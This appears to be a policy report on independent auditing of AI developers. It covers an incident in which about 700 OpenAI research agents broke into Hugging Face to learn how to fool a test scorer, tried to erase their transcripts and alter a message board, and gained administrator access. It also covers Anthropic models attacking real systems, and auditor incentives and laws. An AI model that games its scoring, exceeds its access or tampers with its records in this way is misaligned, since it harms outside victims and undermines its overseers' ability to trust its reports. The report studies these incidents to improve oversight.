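The investigators had to rely solely on OpenAI's word on several points. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, that the investigators were missing no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July, and that the main model was a research model not intended for release. That model, which OpenAI calls HPIM ("highly-persistent internal model"), ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. The investigators could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

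OpenAI redacted details of how it had trained and used HPIM, some quantities, and parts of the investigators' methods. It also limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the other excerpts and marked the paraphrases. They state at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

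### How well the conclusions hold up

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the board, matched to transcripts | Strong, though agents also communicated elsewhere |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts | Good for the scale, weaker for the exact number |
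| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked | The agents' written reasoning | Moderate, since the investigators could not rerun HPIM |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Searches by GPT-5.6 Sol | Weak, because the searches could have missed a few serious cases |
| No agent erased earlier parts of its own transcript by 13 July | The investigators found many attempts but no successes | Moderate, because a successful erasure might leave no trace |
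| Agents did not alter the copy of the board | The investigators found failed attempts only | Moderate, because agents gained more control of OpenAI's systems before OpenAI made the copy |

The conclusion about the agents' motive changed the public account of the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents already believed their tasks had no solution and wanted clues about how to fool the scorer. A company that accepted the first account might respond by hiding the answers better, which would do little to stop agents from trying to fool the scorer.

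### Hugging Face as a second writer

The investigators' two main sources, the transcripts and the copy of the board, came from OpenAI. Hugging Face kept its own records and published a timeline of the intrusion. It reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. The transcripts support that date, because some agents noted that their access had stopped working. Wijk and colleagues also relied on timelines from both companies for some technical details of the attack.

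Hugging Face makes a good second writer because it observed the attack directly and had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI. An auditor could also use its records for a better completeness test, by looking in OpenAI's transcripts for each intrusion Hugging Face listed. This might reveal attackers that never used the message board. The auditor could also ask Hugging Face to check OpenAI's statement that it had seen no agent succeed in creating a Hugging Face account.

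But a victim's logs may record that someone opened a file at a certain time without recording which agent did it or why. The agents also gained extensive access to Hugging Face's systems, and intruders with enough access can alter logs. A company in that position needs an outside witness for its own log too.

### What better records would have changed

Suppose OpenAI had sent hourly checkpoints of its logs to outside witnesses, kept a separate record of every action its agents took, and let the investigators choose transcripts from a complete list of runs.

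| Gap in the evidence | Witnessed checkpoints | Separate record of actions | Samples chosen by the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No times for individual actions | Limit the uncertainty to about an hour | Supply the times | No help |
| Possible changes to old records | Expose them | Expose them if the two records differ | No help |
| Activity lost in resets | No help if nobody logged it | Preserve it | No help |
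| Transcripts that were false from the start | No help | Expose them | No help without another record to compare |
| OpenAI's choice of transcripts | No help | No help | Remove the problem |
| Uncertainty about motives | No help | Little help | Little help |

Checkpoints would have been most useful for the copy of the message board. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, but by its own account agents had gained administrator access to the system behind the board by 19 July. With a checkpoint from 13 July, the investigators could have verified that nobody had changed entries made before then. They could also have checked the transcripts against their original hashes instead of taking OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. But OpenAI had not created the board and would not have thought to witness it, so checkpoints could have covered the board only if OpenAI had logged all activity on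 the underlying system.

The separate record would have to be beyond the agents' reach, on machines they had no credentials for. The *Hearsay* ledger worked well with agents fixing software faults, which is an easier test than agents trying to falsify their records would be. OpenAI built the models and ran the agents, so the separate record would also need to belong to someone else, or at least have an outside witness.

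If the investigators had chosen the transcripts themselves, they might not have needed to wait until 15 August for a nearly complete set. Suppose there were 20,000 runs and they had drawn 299 at random. The expected sample would have included about 18 of the 1,200 agents that used the board, enough to discover the board quickly. But it would have had only about a 15% chance of including any of the eleven agents that GPT-5.6 Sol identified as the attack's main coordinators. To find the coordinators, the investigators would have had to follow messages from one agent to another, so an auditor needs the right to request particular transcripts as well as random ones.

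None of these records would have shown who approved the restart on 7 July. The investigators could have learned that only if OpenAI had logged the decision and they had permission to ask about it.

### METR's proposal and its inquiry at Anthropic

METR published a proposal for incident investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would do this or at least review the work. The central questions are what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them.

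Six of the seven questions investigated at OpenAI closely match questions in the proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym contributed to the behaviour. But Wijk and colleagues list three topics from the proposal that they did not cover: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigation could therefore describe the agents' apparent motives but not explain how those motives arose.

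METR's inquiry at Anthropic has broader terms. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) announced an agreement for METR to investigate.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks at first, with the option to extend |
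| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |

Even before METR had reported anything, the inquiry showed that an auditor's request for complete records can expose gaps in a company's own search. Anthropic had found the first three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

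Anthropic's work also suggests caution about the motives reported at OpenAI. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets, apparently because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had repeatedly written in their reasoning. It later reran one of them, Claude Mythos 5, from points within its transcript, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on its stated reasoning. Wijk and colleagues could not run this kind of test on HPIM, so an agreement for future investigations should require the company to keep a working copy of the model in secure storage.

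As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included no report on the Anthropic incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's 5 November report, on how quickly AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, came from a separate project. For that project, METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about its estimates.

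## Paying auditors and holding them responsible

The most direct evidence on how pay affects an auditor's honesty comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private firm each year to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed who chose these auditors, who paid them and who checked their work.

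The existing system had several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

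The researchers randomly picked about half of 473 plants and changed four things for them:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

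Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it), according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings in the same range, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings that auditors put within the limit, for all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

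Under the old rules, auditors reported 7% of dust readings as above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from attracting better firms.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the cuts came mainly from the worst polluters. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in more than 70% of cases where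 its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where they found it below 1.5 times the limit. An honest AI audit is likewise unlikely to change a developer's behaviour unless somebody acts on bad results.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers made the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which hints that the bonus had an effect. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so another change at the same time could have caused the rise.

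Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses it, the plant can pick a lenient one. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If an assigned auditor's fee doesn't cover the measurements, the auditor may skip them.

The pool also used money the researchers had raised for the study, so the experiment did not test a levy on the plants. It ran for only two years, and auditors might eventually have found ways to collude with the colleges. The researchers estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

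Repeat checks would need to be more frequent in AI audits than they were in Gujarat. An auditor there who falsified reports on ten plants, each with a 20% chance of being checked, would have had only an 11% chance of avoiding every check (0.8¹⁰). At the same rate, an auditor with one AI developer as its only client would have an 80% chance of avoiding a check. A second team should therefore repeat part of every audit of a major developer, for example by recalculating some test scores and tracing a few approvals again.

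Accuracy bonuses are better suited to tests with checkable answers. A second measurement of a chimney's emissions should be close to the first, but two honest specialists may disagree about how serious a failed safety test is. On such questions of judgement, bonuses could lead auditors to guess what the second team would say instead of giving their honest view.

Auditors' assignments should probably last longer than they did in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues note that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so assignments of more than a year may be preferable. An auditor also needs time to learn an AI developer's systems.

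### Rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, had a similar conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans for sale to investors and paid the agencies to rate the packages. Scholl points out in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, but the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. An agency that refused the business would have lost market share immediately.

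Scholl reasons from incentives, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite offer some support for the argument. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and that the difference between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency that borrowers paid with one that investors paid. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

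The first result suggests that some of an audit firm's staff may have a more accurate view than the one the firm publishes. A contract for an AI audit could require the testers to sign the conclusion and to record any disagreement with the manager responsible for keeping the client.

### Who could pay for AI audits

In an appendix on payment, Brundage and colleagues say that philanthropy and AI companies fund most of today's assessments. They worry that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess will become biased, perhaps unconsciously, and end up approving whatever they see. The alternatives they list all have weaknesses too, and include insurers, pools run by regulators, industry levies and payments from business customers in high-risk sectors.

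| Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Work can start at once | The auditor wants to keep the client |
| A pool funded by a levy on developers | No single company can stop paying a strict auditor | Developers may gain control of the pool |
| Government | It has a public duty and can compel access | Low salaries, changing budgets and political pressure |
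| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care mainly about losses that their policies cover |
| Business customers | They may suffer if the system fails | Each may wait for another to pay |
| Philanthropy | The auditor doesn't need the company's money | Donors may lose interest or have ties to developers |

Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve special attention because they have more reason to want an accurate audit. Insurers have less of this incentive for the largest disasters. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident causes $100 million or $5 billion of damage. Insurers may also prefer to keep what they learn about risk private because it helps them set prices.

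Governments can struggle to hire the experts they need. Brundage and colleagues describe how the US aviation regulator could not match private salaries, failed to understand the flawed flight-control software in Boeing's 737 MAX, and classified the software as low-risk. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. By then, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself.

A levy could raise useful sums at a low rate. If five developers each had annual revenue of $20 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year. But a pool run by the developers would be much like a single large client, so an outside body should run it and choose the auditors. The amount a company pays shouldn't depend on how many problems the auditors find.

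Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a funding model because there is little evidence on the alternatives, with the Gujarat experiment a rare exception. A levy, with auditors assigned by an outside party and their work rechecked, would come closest to what worked in Gujarat. Until such a system exists, a company that pays its own auditor could give up some of its influence by paying the whole fee in advance into an account it cannot withdraw from, and by agreeing to a fixed term it cannot cut short because of a finding.

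### What METR's refusal of payment achieves

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its August 2026 investigation beyond free use of the company's models. Donations have made this possible. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

METR still has reasons to stay on good terms with developers. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR says working with unreleased models and receiving free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." It also discloses that it shares a research centre with AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff. METR says it otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

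Critics want more distance between auditors and developers. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. But few people have the necessary skills, and most of them have probably worked with or for a developer. A realistic policy would make these ties public and keep anyone with close ties off the team that writes the conclusion.

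Unpaid work can also come with conditions. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR approved the final text. An evaluator that needs access to a company's next model may soften its report even if the company has never paid it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' access and finances to be secure whatever the auditors find. A contract could secure that access by guaranteeing it for the next two major models before the first report is due.

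### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic chose to pay an evaluator directly. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work.

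The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025 they had announced a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to TechInformed, the plan was to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and give tens of thousands of Accenture's developers Anthropic's coding tool. Accenture announced its purchase of Faculty in January 2026. eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) reports that Faculty had already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on safety, and that its chief executive would become Accenture's chief technology officer.

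The conflict goes beyond the evaluation fee, because Accenture's consultants would have a harder time persuading clients to use Claude if Faculty reported that it was unsafe. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

Anthropic has acknowledged that the funding is not ideal. It says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent and no settled funding system exists, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts that view with the deal Anthropic announced. Until such funding exists, Anthropic plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements, according to *Anthropic, ACN To Invest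 $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* (Asianet Newsable). It is also talking to METR and other nonprofits about pilots that the nonprofits would pay for themselves.

This is a reasonable defence of paying for the work, since waiting for a public fund could mean months or years without an embedded evaluator, but it does less to justify choosing a business partner. Still, Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, which a small evaluator might not be, and its other clients would have reason to distrust it if it overlooked a serious danger. Anthropic also cites Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, though that knowledge comes partly from the same work that creates the conflict of interest.

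On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times gives its minimum conditions:

- AI developers should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them.
- It should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

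The letter's conditions allow a developer to pay an evaluator. Anthropic does not own Accenture, and a fixed fee would meet the third condition, but their joint business group appears to breach the second. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a blog post about private tests of language models, warns of similar conflicts of interest when the firms that run the tests have leading AI companies as clients.

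METR appears to meet all three conditions, but the conditions do not cover free computing or personal ties. A stricter version of the letter would include conditions on both, and on whether the developer can end the evaluator's access after a bad report.

Anthropic could reduce the problem without ending the deal. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the arrangement is not exclusive, and Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. A nonprofit evaluator could repeat a random sample of Faculty's tests, as the colleges did in Gujarat. Accenture could also ensure that nobody who earns money from selling Claude decides the pay or promotion of Faculty's evaluators.

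### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023 that governments license private organisations to oversee AI developers. Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, introduced a similar plan for "independent verification organisations" in June 2025. Freedman (2026), Fathom's chief executive, argues that people should not have to rely on a company to disclose that its model has behaved dangerously.

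In Scholl's summary, the government sets standards for outcomes, such as how safe a system must be, and licenses the verifiers. Developers may choose to join, and those that a verifier certifies get partial protection from lawsuits. The government can withdraw a verifier's licence if it fails to ensure the standards are met. In Hadfield and Clark's version, a verifier can also penalise a developer. Scholl says that under Fathom's plan a verifier's only real sanction is to refuse certification, and that the verifier would lose a paying client by doing so.

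Supporters hope that competition will lead verifiers to develop better tests. Scholl replies that verifiers will compete on speed and price instead, and do only the minimum that the government requires. In most markets, customers can object to lax checking. The buyer of a house wants it to meet the fire code, even if the builder would like to save money. But some buyers of AI may prefer a product with fewer restrictions, since much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

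Freedman shares part of this concern. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that need large developers' money could "start rubber-stamping stuff". He proposes licensing, but Scholl's example of the rating agencies shows that a licence is not enough if the government rarely checks auditors' work or is unwilling to withdraw the licence.

Random assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient verifiers, but Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests a way to keep verifiers competing without letting developers pick the winners. Auditors there could not compete for a plant's favour, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. A government could likewise assign verifiers at random and give more assignments to those whose findings are most often confirmed by repeat checks.

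This requires measuring accuracy, which is hardest for rare disasters. A verifier that misses a one-in-a-thousand danger will usually look as good as one that finds it. The government could plant problems and see which verifiers report them. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that proposes a contract in which the person paying for the monitoring secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor notices. In an AI audit, the regulator and one senior person at the developer could add a fake waiver to a copy of the records, or give the verifier a test model with a known hidden fault. Verifiers that miss the planted problem would lose assignments.

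Planted problems measure only the ability to find faults that someone has already thought of. Scholl is probably right that most verifiers will aim for the minimum standard, so lawmakers should set it at a level they would be content for every developer to meet exactly. Hadfield and Clark's proposal would benefit from support outside the industry, because Clark's employer would be one of the supervised companies.

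### When an auditor gets it wrong

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen roughly $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was therefore checking some work that it had helped to design, and its staff had strong reasons to keep the client happy. (Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, but it had separated before Enron collapsed.)

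Andersen's clients abandoned it after the scandal. In 2002, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little remained of the business.

Penalties for auditors can also be too light. Scholl notes that the auditor of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, was fined just $745,000. He adds that governments have deliberately avoided destroying another large accounting firm because so few are left.

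A rough calculation gives the penalty needed to deter lenient reports. Suppose an honest report would cost an auditor business worth *B*, and a lenient one has a probability *p* of leading to a penalty *L*. An auditor that cares only about money will be lenient if *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, so the penalty must be at least *B* / *p*.

| Situation | Business lost by honesty | Chance of a penalty | Penalty needed |
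|---|---|---|---|
| The client can replace the auditor, and nobody repeats its work | $20 million | 10% | $200 million |
| The client can replace the auditor, but a second team often repeats its work | $20 million | 50% | $40 million |
| An outside body assigns the auditor, and a second team often repeats its work | $1 million | 50% | $2 million |

Delay makes penalties less effective. If an auditor values money a year from now at 10% less than money today, each year of delay cuts a penalty's present value by a tenth. A penalty imposed after ten years would have to be about $570 million to have the same effect as an immediate penalty of $200 million. Few AI evaluators could pay that, and METR's recent commitments total only $71 million. Assignment and repeat checks therefore look more practical than enormous lawsuits.

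The formula also treats an audit firm as one person. The partner responsible for Enron's account stood to gain from keeping the client, while the losses fell on thousands of colleagues who had never worked on the account. Penalties should therefore reach the people who sign an opinion, who could have to return bonuses or be barred from audits for several years. This would also let a regulator punish misconduct without closing one of the few organisations able to test models for biological risks.

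An auditor should not be held responsible for every mistake, since even careful work can miss a well-planned deception. Suppose an auditor reviewing the disputed release of 5 March concludes that the company followed its release policy, but the approval later turns out to have left out a failing report from the outside laboratory. If the auditor never asked the laboratory for its list of reports, the auditor should be responsible for missing the report. If the auditor did ask and the laboratory lied, most of the blame belongs to the laboratory and anyone at the company who knew. The auditor's working notes would usually show what it asked and what the laboratory answered, so the contract should require the auditor to keep them and have a witness cosign their hash.

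A contract between the company and its auditor may give no rights to customers who relied on the report. Customers can ask the auditor to name them as intended readers and to accept a stated amount of liability to them, backed by insurance. This matters more under the licensing plans Scholl describes, because a certified developer would have partial protection from lawsuits. If the verifier has no money either, an injured person may have nobody to claim from. The developer should lose its protection if it misled the verifier.

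### What a witness risks by signing falsely

A witness's work leaves less room for disputed judgement than an auditor's. A witness promises to cosign only checkpoints that extend the ones it has already cosigned. If it cosigns two checkpoints of the same log with the same size but different roots, anyone who has both checkpoints and the witness's public key can prove that it broke the promise. The proof doesn't require interviewing staff or arguing about what a careful professional would have done.

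The proof exists only if someone has both checkpoints, so the risk to a dishonest witness depends on whether readers compare the checkpoints they have received.

Bribing one witness achieves little. With ten witnesses and a quorum of seven, an operator needs four dishonest witnesses to present a split view. If the deception is worth $10 million to the operator, it can offer those four at most $2.5 million each on average. Any of them could take the money and then expose the others.

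Readers could require each witness to deposit money that it loses if someone presents two conflicting cosignatures. If there is a 50% chance that both versions are discovered, a $5 million deposit would cancel out a $2.5 million bribe. Most universities and small log operators could not afford that, and for them the main deterrent is losing their place on readers' lists. A smaller deposit, part of which goes to whoever presents the proof, would at least give people a reason to compare checkpoints.

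Two conflicting cosignatures prove that the witness's key signed both checkpoints, but not that the witness was dishonest. Someone may have stolen the key, or the witness may have restored an old backup and lost its record of the last checkpoint it signed. Readers should stop trusting the key's signatures whatever the cause, but claims for damages should depend on whether the witness acted deliberately or carelessly.

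Some failures leave no such proof. A witness that signs every checkpoint without verifying it, like the auditors in Gujarat who reported readings without taking them, looks reliable as long as the log's operator is honest. Readers can catch this by running their own test log and occasionally sending the witness a checkpoint with an invalid consistency proof, which a working witness will refuse to sign. A witness can also favour an operator's rival by delaying the operator's checkpoints and then blaming the network. Regularly measuring response times from several places would make that excuse harder to believe.

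Letting the operator pay is less of a problem for witnesses than for auditors, because a witness's decision follows a fixed rule that outsiders can test. A flat annual fee, paid in advance, is probably acceptable. The contract should not let the operator withhold the fee over a refused checkpoint, since an operator trying to rewrite its log would have a reason to call the refusal a fault in the service.

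## What obliges a developer to accept an audit

A developer can usually refuse an audit if it dislikes the terms. As of November 2026, Illinois is the only US state with a law that will require companies building the most advanced AI models to hire independent auditors, starting in 2028. Other laws require logs, published safety plans or the registration of auditors. None of the rules in the table requires a witness or a log that its keeper cannot secretly rewrite.

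| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires | Who may see the result | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A yearly independent audit | The public and state officials, with redactions | 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state recognition | Criteria for recognising auditors, but no audits | The state sees each auditor's yearly report on its methods | The state must set criteria by 1 January 2028 | Loss of recognition |
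| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits compliance with state law | Registration, independence and a written report | The audited company | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety plans and incident reports, but no audits | The public sees the plans, and officials see the incident reports | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
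| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Very large frontier developers, for the strictest duty | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier | The verifier sees unredacted material | Not law | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Authorities, on request | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
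| White House Accord | The six companies that signed it | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody has an enforceable right | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

### Illinois's yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, a large developer of such models must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has complied.

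The framework has to describe how the company reviews risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model. An auditor would therefore have a reason to trace an approval like the disputed one of 4 March if the failed test concerned a catastrophic risk. The Act limits that term to a few dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The audit would not cover a failed test for bad mortgage advice.

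The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But it may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and make the auditor read everything on the company's premises. A strict ban on notes would leave the auditor with few working papers to defend its conclusion if someone challenged it.

The auditor's report must say whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess internal controls, and describe the methods and the information reviewed. The Act does not require the report to list what the company refused to show. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. DLA Piper (2026) notes that state officials have no explicit right to the unredacted report. But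 the Act exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one.

The company must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. The audit provisions don't require the same for the logs, test results and messages behind the report, so a company could delete that evidence. An auditor could partly make up for this by printing the latest root hash of the governance log in its report, which would give every reader of the published version a copy of the hash outside the company.

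Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on what the audit finds. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so someone will probably have to decide whether a joint business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture counts.

Separately from the audit, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. Most of the definition requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents broke into the company, would probably have to be reported only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

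The Act may help auditors hear from staff. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to employees who use it, and covered employees can also call a state hotline. Employees who distrust an assessor's reporting rules could use these channels instead.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Wilson Sonsini notes that it rules out private lawsuits, so a customer who thinks an audit was a sham can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under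 the Act.

### California's rules for auditors

California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates what its author's office calls a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Under its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. A state agency will instead recognise auditors that show expertise and independence. This is a voluntary version of the licensed private verifiers that Hadfield and Clark proposed.

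Developers do have one reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. A careful developer could show a jury its audit report, and an injured person could still argue that the auditor had missed something. Because the audit can be challenged in this way, the arrangement seems better for the public than partial immunity.

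The other law, AB 1405, regulates the people who sell audits. From 2029, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A study of whether models deceive their developer, like Apollo's at OpenAI, may therefore fall outside the definition.

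AB 1405 handles evidence better than the Illinois law does. The auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access available, so it should show any significant refusal by the company to provide them. The auditor must also keep the documents supporting its results for at least ten years, and these could include a root hash of the governance log. But the auditor only has to give the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish it.

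The independence rules bar auditors from checking systems they helped build. They also bar anyone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Earlier versions of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law forbids job talks only while the person is taking part in the audit. An auditor who wants a job with the developer could start negotiating the day after signing the report, and might soften the report to improve their chances.

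### New York and the federal bill

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's earlier law on frontier developers requires an audit, although advocates had pushed for one, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. DLA Piper explains that developers must publish safety frameworks, follow them, and send officials risk assessments and incident reports. Officials therefore rely mainly on what developers write about themselves. A developer can be penalized for a false report, but the reporting duties don't put anyone inside the company to detect one.

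The FRONTIER Act would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as still before two committees in early September. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act's strictest duty applies to "very large" developers, which PolicyRisk's *HR9925* describes as those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. Each would have to retain a licensed verifier. According to the sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. In Illinois, the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, which the company can write to be easy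 to follow.

The bill's penalties also grow the longer a violation lasts. A single year-long violation could cost $365 million, more than a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

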